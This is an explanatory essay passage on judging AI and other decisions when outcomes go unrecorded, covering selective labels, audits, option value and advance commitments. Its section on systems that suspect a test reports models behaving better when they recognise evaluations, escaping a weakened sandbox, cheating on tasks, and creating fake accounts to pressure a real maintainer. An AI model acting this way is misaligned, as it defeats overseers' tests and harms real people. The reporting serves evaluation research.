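So far, the AI has chosen which messages to forward using only recorded information and chance. Suppose instead that a nurse phoned each of the 10,000 patients and was more likely to forward a patient's message if the patient sounded ill, but nobody recorded how the patients sounded.

| How the patient sounded | Messages | Forwarded | Harms among forwarded | Harms if the nurse had forwarded all |
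|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathless | 1,000 | 500 | 18 | 36 |
| Well | 9,000 | 500 | 2 | 36 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 72 |

The true rate for forwarding everything is 0.72%. The network has only the bottom row, without its last entry, so it estimates 2%. Breathlessness is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both the decision and the outcome. The doubly robust estimator doesn't help, because both of its parts come from the same incomplete records. Another ten years of such records would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate near 2%.

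*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with decision-makers who know more than the records show. Without further assumptions, its methods give a range of possible answers. To get a single number, the paper assumes that the recorded information accounts for who was selected and that every kind of case had a reasonable chance of selection.

That last assumption, called overlap, fails for the clinics' 800,000 unread messages. The AI never forwards a message that it classes as routine, so $\mu$ is zero for forwarding these messages and calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. A computer may not report an error, however. Suppose the network uses the inverse propensity formula to estimate how many emergencies doctors would find if the AI forwarded all 1,000,000 messages. Each message the AI forwarded has a weight of 1, and each unread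 message has a weight of zero because its recorded action was "answer". The formula gives 900 emergencies, which amounts to assuming that the unread messages contain none.

### The people whom judges jailed

This is the selective labels problem, and it is common. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a hospital learns only the results of tests it carries out. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also found examples in child welfare, hiring, policing and wildlife conservation. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that people who train a model on such data want $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, the probability of the outcome for anyone with characteristics $X$, but the data give $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$, the probability for people with those characteristics whom a decision-maker selected.

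*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), the best-known study of this problem, examines bail decisions. American judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. If a judge jails someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime or failed to return to court if released. The study used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to test whether an algorithm could make these decisions better.

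Researchers compared an algorithm with judges by using differences in how lenient the judges were. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 12 fail to return to court, while a strict judge releases 80, of whom 10 fail to return. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90 and jails the 10 it rates riskiest. If 5 of those 10 are among the 12 who failed to return, only 7 of the algorithm's 80 released defendants fail to return, compared with the strict judge's 10. The comparison doesn't require guessing how anyone would have behaved, because the lenient judge released all 90.

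*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls this method "contraction". It uses the outcomes of people whom the lenient judge released to estimate what would have happened if a court had jailed more of them. It can't estimate what would have happened if the court had released the other 10.

In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Crime here mainly means failing to return to court. The algorithm could instead jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. They also found that these gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities. But a policy that jails 41.9% fewer people has to release many whom the judges jailed, so the second figure relies partly on estimates of how those people would have behaved. Those estimates could be too optimistic if judges had noticed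 something alarming in court that the records omit.

The clinics could try the same approach if some of their sites forwarded more messages than others. Suppose the most cautious site forwards 30% of its messages and the rest forward 20%. If their patients are similar, the cautious site's records show what the others miss in the next 10%, but no site reads the remaining 70%. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* suggests filling such gaps by assuming that experts are right when they consistently agree. That may be reasonable for judges with long experience, but the clinics can't use it to find out whether their AI is missing emergencies, because they would be assuming that it isn't.

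### Reading a random sample

The network can again have doctors read a random sample of the unread messages. Suppose they read 3,000 of the 800,000 and find no emergencies. By the rule of three, the network can be 95% confident that at most about 1 in 1,000 unread messages is an emergency, or about 800 in total. The AI therefore catches at least 53% of all emergencies. Without this sample, the network could reach a similar limit only by assuming that unread messages were at most about a quarter as risky as forwarded ones.

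The sample is too small to show that the AI is good. An audit of this size will find no missed emergencies about 69% of the time if the AI misses 100 a year, and about 3% of the time if it misses 900. Doctors can also make mistakes. If they recognise only 80% of the emergencies they read about, the upper limit on missed emergencies rises from 800 to 1,000 a year.

Unlike capture-recapture, an audit doesn't need independent lists, because the network sets each message's chance of selection. Those chances can differ between messages, as long as the network knows them. Suppose the AI rates 80,000 of the unread messages as slightly worrying and the other 720,000 as routine, and that 90 of 100 hidden emergencies are in the slightly worrying group. A simple random sample of 3,000 messages would contain an average of about 0.4 hidden emergencies. If doctors instead read 2,000 slightly worrying messages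 and 1,000 routine ones, they would find an average of about 2.3, six times as many.

The disadvantage is that each routine message that doctors read now represents 720 others. If they find no emergency among the 1,000 they read, the limit for that group alone is about 2,160, compared with 800 for all the unread messages under the simple sample. Concentrating on worrying messages is better for finding mistakes that the AI almost flagged, but worse for ruling out a large number of confident mistakes. A network with the resources should do both.

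### What an audit costs and when it is ethical

If a doctor takes two minutes to read and classify a message, an audit of 3,000 takes 100 hours. Reducing the upper limit on missed emergencies from 800 to 80 would require reading about 30,000 messages and finding no missed emergencies among them. That would take 1,000 hours, more than half a year's work for one doctor. Reading all 800,000 messages would take almost 27,000 hours. The first 100 hours are clearly worth it, because they reduce the limit from 800,000 to 800. Whether the next 900 are worth it depends on what else the doctors could do with the time.

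Reading extra messages does patients little harm, though people who expected only a computer to see their messages may object. The network should tell patients about the audit in advance and have doctors read the messages promptly enough to help anyone in danger. This limits what the audit can measure, because once a doctor has called a patient in, nobody can find out whether the missed emergency would have ended in serious harm. Letting doctors watch without acting would answer that question, but it would be indefensible.

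Some audits are much harder to justify because they require changing a decision about someone. A court could learn a lot by releasing a random sample of the people it would normally jail, but those released might hurt someone who never agreed to take part. A bank that lends to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject mainly risks its own money, although borrowers who can't repay will suffer too.

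Random decisions are easiest to defend in borderline cases, where the people in charge don't know which option is better but must choose one. The clinics' random forwarding of borderline messages is an example. If a court did the same, it would learn about defendants near the borderline but not about those whom every judge would jail, and there may be no acceptable way to find out what they would do if released.

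### Systems that suspect a test

A patient's message stays the same whether or not a doctor reads it, but an AI model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

Researchers were already worried in 2025 that AI models might behave better when they recognise a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test. When Anthropic researchers weakened the model's internal signs of recognition, misbehaviour increased in some cases. The model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement.

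Models' suspicion that they are being tested had become a bigger problem by late 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version with stricter safeguards, also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The fall from 39% to 3.1% could reflect better training, more suspicion or both.

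The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test in July and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Newer models behaved better when researchers replayed the situation in simulation. Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether the improvement came from training or from the models noticing the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

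Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise against dismissing bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The maintainer in July was a real person, and a model that too readily decides that people are simulated is also dangerous in ordinary use.

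Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in an OpenAI safety test with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Models that worked out that the test measured whether they respected warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions did so only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick.

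Hsu and Arnesen then varied what the models were told. Mentioning that there was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong objective moved the results substantially in opposite directions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) does report a large effect from adding one line, in a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on a task fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's hardly changed. However, the line said that the benchmark measured "agent behaviour", so it also hinted at the objective.

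In principle, researchers could correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested the way off-policy evaluation corrects for an old policy. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 80% of tests but only 10% of real use, it will misbehave in 2.8% of tests and 9.1% of real cases. Weighting each unsuspicious test by $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$ and each suspicious one by $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$ would recover the 9.1%.

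If the model becomes suspicious in 99% of tests, the first weight rises to 90, and the estimate depends almost entirely on a few cases. If it suspects every test, there is no overlap, as with messages that the AI never forwards. The correction also requires knowing when the model is suspicious, because suspicion it doesn't reveal is a hidden confounder. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

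One response is to make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and tested whether the models could tell such scenarios from real use. But OpenAI has found that a setting that seemed real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, so evaluators have to keep updating their tests.

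Another response is to audit real use. If a company picks records at random after the model has acted, the choice can't have influenced what the model did. The six OpenAI models still mentioned being tested in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases, but real cases are the ones that matter anyway. An audit finds a failure only after it has happened, so it is useful for measuring common misbehaviour but a poor way to find out whether a model would do something catastrophic. For that, developers still need tests, along with evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in them.

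### Outcomes that would have removed the observers

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes the past look safer than it was. The paper is mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions.

Let $P$ be the probability of a catastrophe during some period of the past, and $Q$ the probability that humanity survives if it happens. Given that we are here, the probability that the catastrophe happened is

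$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{we exist}) = \frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

Ćirković and colleagues divide $P$ by this to get what they call the overconfidence parameter:

$$\eta = \frac{1-P+PQ}{Q}.$$

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of $P = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.1$. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, a supervolcano would erupt on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets with people, and only 50 of these, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. As $Q$ approaches zero, $\eta$ grows without limit. They conclude that the historical record should give us no confidence about events that would certainly have killed everyone, but accept that other evidence can help, such as counting the asteroids near Earth.

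Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the calculation ignores what our survival tells us. Suppose there have been $n$ periods, each with a probability $p$ of an eruption, and people survive each eruption with probability $q$. The probability of a history with $k$ eruptions, all of which people survive, is

$$\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,q^k.$$

Ćirković and colleagues' model contains the same expression in different notation. Apart from $q^k$, it is the probability of getting $k$ heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. The factor $q^k$ doesn't contain $p$, so it doesn't affect the estimate of $p$. Someone who has seen one eruption in 11 periods should therefore estimate $p$ at about 1 in 11, as they would for a coin.

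The factor of 5.5 comes from taking survival as given and estimating $p$ only from the number of eruptions. One eruption in 11 periods then fits best with $p = 1/2$. But people would have had only about a 0.14% chance of surviving all 11 periods if $p$ were 1/2, compared with about 39% if $p$ were 1/11, which is some 280 times higher. Survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower value, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out.

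A defender of the anthropic shadow could answer that we were bound to find a history of survival, whatever the risk. Thomas compares this to studying the Mediterranean diet by seeking out people who follow it and have reached 100. Their survival is no evidence about the diet, because the researcher chose them because they had survived. It would be strong evidence if the researcher had picked them when they were young and all of them had reached 100. To decide which case is closer to ours, Thomas imagines a Martian watching from a safe distance, who could have seen humanity die out. Humanity's survival is clearly evidence for the Martian, and people on Earth know almost exactly the same facts, which suggests that it is evidence for them too.

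Thomas acknowledges that one step is controversial, because philosophers disagree about how to reason when the number of observers depends on chance. Still, the argument is convincing for this model, and it means that a long history of survival is evidence of low risk. But chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, and four years without human extinction rule out, with 95% confidence, only a constant risk above about 53% a year. Settling the dispute about the shadow would hardly change that limit.

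Ordinary survivorship bias is a more practical concern. If the clinics ask last year's patients how the AI's advice turned out, those who died can't reply. But here the network can look for the missing patients in the death register, and should do so before trusting the survey.

### Outcomes that nobody is competent to judge

Even a complete record would not settle whether the frail patient who died at home had a good outcome. Doctors may disagree about this because they value different things, and asking more of them would only measure their opinions more precisely.

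The network can still measure the parts of the outcome that people agree on. Suppose that, for patients like this one, going to hospital adds 4 days of life on average but means spending 8 more days in hospital. Going to hospital is then better for anyone who thinks a day there is worth more than half a day at home. Data about outcomes cannot settle how much a day in hospital is worth, but the AI could ask patients, and the network could check how often the AI's advice matched their answers.

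*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes evaluating bail policies by putting a number on the harm of each missed court date or new crime, and another on the harm of jailing someone. Records can help show how many of each a policy leads to, but someone has to decide how many nights in jail are as bad as one missed court date. Publishing the ratio between these harms at which the preferred policy changes lets people with different values draw their own conclusions.

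Advice that no expert can evaluate is a harder case. Suppose the AI recommends an unusual combination of drugs based on patterns in millions of records that no doctor could check. The network can ask it to predict something measurable, such as the patient's blood pressure in a month, and check the prediction. It can also mix in cases with known answers, provided the AI doesn't recognise them as tests, though doing well on these is only indirect evidence about the cases that nobody understands. It can also send the same case twice with an irrelevant detail changed, such as the patient's name. If the AI consistently recommends the drugs for Anna but advises against them for an otherwise identical Maria, the network has found a fault, even if nobody knows which advice was better.

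## When does waiting for evidence cost more than acting?

People who don't know whether an AI system is harmful can often postpone the decision and look for more evidence. This may prevent a serious mistake, but if the system is harmful, it keeps doing harm while they look. The choice depends on how much harm the delay allows and how likely the evidence is to lead them to the right decision.

### What a study is worth

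Suppose a regulator suspects that the clinics' AI gives advice about medicines that slowly damages patients' kidneys. Requiring a pharmacist to check this advice would cost $5 million over the life of the system. The suspicion has a 10% chance of being right, and if it is, the harm to patients would be equivalent to losing $100 million if nobody intervened.

Never intervening has an expected cost of $10 million, so a regulator with no prospect of learning more should pay the $5 million for the pharmacists. If a study could immediately reveal whether the suspicion was right, the regulator would pay for the pharmacists only if it was, for an expected cost of $0.5 million. The study would therefore be worth up to $4.5 million. Health economists call this figure the expected value of perfect information. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* explains that it is the most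 anyone should pay for further research on a decision.

Real studies take time. If the study takes a year, and patients suffer a share $f$ of the total harm during that year, the expected cost of waiting, in millions of dollars, is

$$0.1 \times (100f + 5).$$

Waiting is better than acting now if less than 45% of the harm happens during the year, and worse if more than 45% does. Waiting costs $3.5 million at 30% and $6.5 million at 60%.

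These figures are for a case in which the study is free and never wrong, the regulator responds as soon as the results arrive, and the pharmacists cost the same whenever they start and prevent all of the remaining harm. If patients would suffer 30% of the harm during the study, rather than 10%, acting now is better whenever the chance of harm is above about 14%.

### Rare, delayed and hidden harms

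Now suppose the study detects real harm only with probability $s$, though it still never raises a false alarm. If it misses the harm, patients suffer all of it, so waiting costs

$$0.1 \times \big[s\,(100f + 5) + (1-s)\,100\big].$$

| Share of the harm suffered during the study | Cost of waiting for a perfect study | Cost if the study detects real harm half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.5 million | $5.25 million |
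| 30% | $3.5 million | $6.75 million |
| 45% | $5 million | $7.5 million |
| 60% | $6.5 million | $8.25 million |

A study that misses half of real harms is not worth waiting for, even if the wait hurts nobody. If patients suffer 30% of the harm during the year of waiting, the study has to detect real harm at least 77% of the time to be worth waiting for.

Rare harms are hard to detect. If the AI doubled the clinics' rate of serious harm, their year-long trial on a million messages would show a statistically significant increase less than a fifth of the time. Waiting for such a weak study would cost nearly $9 million. The regulator could instead intervene whenever the AI's half of the trial had more harms than the other half. This rule would detect the doubling about seven times in eight, but it would also raise a false alarm about 44% of the time when the AI was no worse. Waiting would still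 cost about $6.3 million under this rule.

A delayed harm makes the study longer. If patients suffer 30% of the harm each year and the results take two years, even a perfect study costs $6.5 million. If the clinics' records never link kidney damage to the AI's advice, the study detects nothing and waiting costs $10 million, the same as never intervening. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

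When a study is too weak to justify waiting, the regulator has to decide on the current odds, and these may favor not acting. If the chance of harm were 2%, for example, never intervening would have an expected cost of $2 million, less than the cost of the pharmacists.

### Decisions that are hard to reverse

Waiting is worth more when one of the options can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher developed this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Henry developed it separately in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

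Suppose such a road is worth 60, and the forest is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. On average the forest is worth 50, so planners who have to decide now should build. But if they will soon learn what the forest is worth, they can keep it if it is worth 100 and build the road if it is worth nothing, for an average of 80. Writing $F$ for the value of the forest and $R$ for that of the road, the option value is

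$$E[\max(F, R)] - \max(E[F], E[R]) = 80 - 60 = 20.$$

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) describes this as the value of information to someone who has not yet built. This value is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the planner disliking risk. Planners who use the average value of the forest, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, leave out the value of information and will build too often. A planner should still build immediately if a delay would cost more than 20.

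Irreversible damage is a reason to act early, but money spent on a precaution may also be impossible to recover. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example in which these two kinds of irreversibility compete. A policy to stop some pollution costs $2 billion and has expected benefits of $2.5 billion, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours it. In ten years, people will learn whether each ton of pollution does 50% less or 50% more damage than expected. If the pollutant decays at 2% a year, waiting is better by $87 million, because there is an even chance of avoiding the expense. If it decays at 1% a year, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is better by $162 million.

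*Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) reports that in several models of climate change, the unrecoverable cost of cutting emissions mattered more than the persistence of greenhouse gases, so those models favoured waiting. They left out catastrophes. Models that included catastrophes could favour earlier cuts, but only if the risk of catastrophe rose strongly with the concentration of greenhouse gases. Similarly, the possibility of an AI catastrophe justifies an early restriction only if the restriction would make the catastrophe less likely or less severe.

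A restriction that is easy to lift avoids much of the conflict between acting and waiting for evidence. Suppose the pharmacists cost $1 million a year for five years, and the regulator can dismiss them if the study finds no harm. Acting now while running the study then has an expected cost of $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for waiting. This works only if the restriction doesn't prevent the study. Pharmacists could record the dangerous advice they stop, but a regulator who banned the AI would learn nothing more about how it performs in use.

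### What delay has cost

By the early 1950s, researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts that the first American regulation came in 1966 and required only a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had confirmed the danger in their own research but publicly stressed the uncertainty. In 1998 the four largest agreed to a settlement estimated to cost $200–240 billion over its first 25 years.

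The record on climate change is similar. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's scientists later made mostly accurate projections of global warming, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

In both cases, the people with the best evidence benefited from delay. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* acknowledges that AI companies may not behave the same way. The worked example assumes a study that ends after a year, but opponents of regulation can always ask for another study. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recalls the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's warning that ever more refined measurement could become a permanent reason to delay. A regulator who decides to wait should therefore set a date for the decision and make sure someone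 independent can see the evidence.

### How often warnings are wrong

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which someone had claimed that regulators acted against a risk that was minor or didn't exist. They concluded that only four were false alarms. In most of the others, they found that the risk was real, that scientists had not settled the question, or that regulators had not acted.

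One of the four was the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976. Over 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came, and the vaccine gave about one in 100,000 of them a paralysing illness. Another was saccharin, an artificial sweetener that caused cancer in rats. American regulators proposed a ban in 1977, but Congress required warning labels instead. It dropped the labels in 2000, after researchers concluded that the rats' tumours arose in a way that doesn't apply to people.

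The review counted four false alarms among 88 cases, but this is not the rate at which warnings turn out to be wrong, because the 88 were cases that critics of regulation had complained about. The list leaves out false alarms that nobody noticed, such as a useful product that a company never developed because approval would have cost too much. Counting unsettled cases as not being false alarms also favours regulators. The agency isn't neutral either, since the report containing the review recommends wider use of the precautionary principle, according to PreventionWeb.

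Regulators don't need to know exactly how often warnings are right. If a restriction costs $5 million and prevents $100 million of harm when the warning is right, acting is worthwhile as long as more than one warning in twenty is right. If the restriction cost $50 million, more than half of the warnings would have to be right.

Excessive caution has also killed people. Streptokinase dissolves the blood clots that cause heart attacks. *Cumulative Meta-Analysis of Therapeutic Trials for Myocardial Infarction* (Lau et al., 1992) combined the results of its trials in the order in which they finished. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had together shown that the drug reduced deaths by about a quarter, a statistically significant result. Researchers ran another 25 trials with 34,542 patients by 1988, and these hardly changed the estimate. American regulators didn't approve the drug for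 intravenous use in heart attacks until 1987. If 10% of untreated patients died, the drug would have saved about 24 lives for every 1,000 people treated.

Doctors and companies also contributed to the delay, since they could have looked at the combined results earlier. The regulators had a reason to be cautious. Waiting for a good trial would have been right for the drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, two of which turned out to be deadly, but by 1973 the trials of streptokinase had already answered the main question.

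### How well people have predicted AI

Anyone who decides to wait has to predict how much will happen in the meantime. Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts about the previous 18 months. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026.

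Todd also underestimated how quickly AI would progress. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

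Several of these forecasts were wrong for the same reason. Progress sped up in 2024, and many forecasters doubted that the faster pace would last. Forecasts made a little later or for a shorter period were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On a test of hacking skills, though, the median forecast was 62% and the actual score was 82%.

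Fast progress in capabilities also doesn't necessarily mean fast growth in harm. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and the wider economy by now. Policymakers also need to forecast how much a policy would change the outcome, which is harder. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but nobody has yet shown that they do as well on questions about a policy's effects.

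Underestimating the pace of change makes waiting look cheaper than it is. If the regulator expects patients to suffer 30% of the harm during the study, but the AI spreads twice as fast as expected and they suffer 60%, waiting will cost $6.5 million instead of $3.5 million. A policy that responds to what AI systems can actually do depends less on accurate forecasts.

### Deciding on the response in advance

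During the swine flu scare, one option was to make the vaccine, store it, and use it only if the flu began to spread. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes a similar approach to AI. A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain capability, and to delay the model if the protections aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer would first have to ensure that users could not easily get this help. People who disagree about whether a model will ever be this dangerous can still agree on what to do if it is.

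Such a commitment saves time after the evidence arrives. Suppose the study of the clinics' AI takes a year, and legislators then need another year to agree on a response. If patients suffer 30% of the harm each year, waiting costs $6.5 million. If everyone has already agreed to bring in the pharmacists if the result is bad, waiting costs $3.5 million.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks of this kind. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, which is set below the level the company considers critical.

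An early warning has to leave enough time to respond. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, or about 6 percentage points a month. If scores on a test of dangerous skills rose as quickly, and the safeguards took six months to build, the warning would have to come about 36 points below the dangerous level. Many triggers are also less precise than a test score. For example, a company may have to judge whether its own model would "significantly assist" an attacker. A reasonable solution is to act when the company can't rule out the danger, as Anthropic did, even if the trigger hasn't clearly been met. But a company could decline to be so cautious next time.

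The developer also has to keep its promise. Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough, but dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

The argument has some force. Suppose a pause costs $5 million and there is a 10% chance of harm costing $100 million, but rivals would cause 60% of that harm anyway. Pausing alone would then have an expected cost of $11 million, compared with $10 million for doing nothing. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise does little good if the company can withdraw it when keeping it becomes expensive. If a test detects real danger 90% of the time and the developer keeps its promise 80% of the time, the developer will respond to real danger only 72% of the time. That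 is below the 77% needed in the clinics' example, so acting now would be better than relying on the promise.

California's SB 53 makes these promises somewhat more reliable. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. However, a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law makes it harder to break a promise secretly but not to withdraw one. A commitment shared by all the main developers, or written into law, would be harder to abandon and would address Anthropic's objection about rivals, but it would also be harder to correct if the trigger turned out to be badly chosen.

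Such commitments can also protect against too much caution. A regulator could agree in advance to remove the pharmacists if they found fewer than a stated number of dangerous pieces of advice among 100,000 they checked. Regulators could likewise have decided in 1970 how large a reduction in deaths across all the trials combined would be enough to approve streptokinase.
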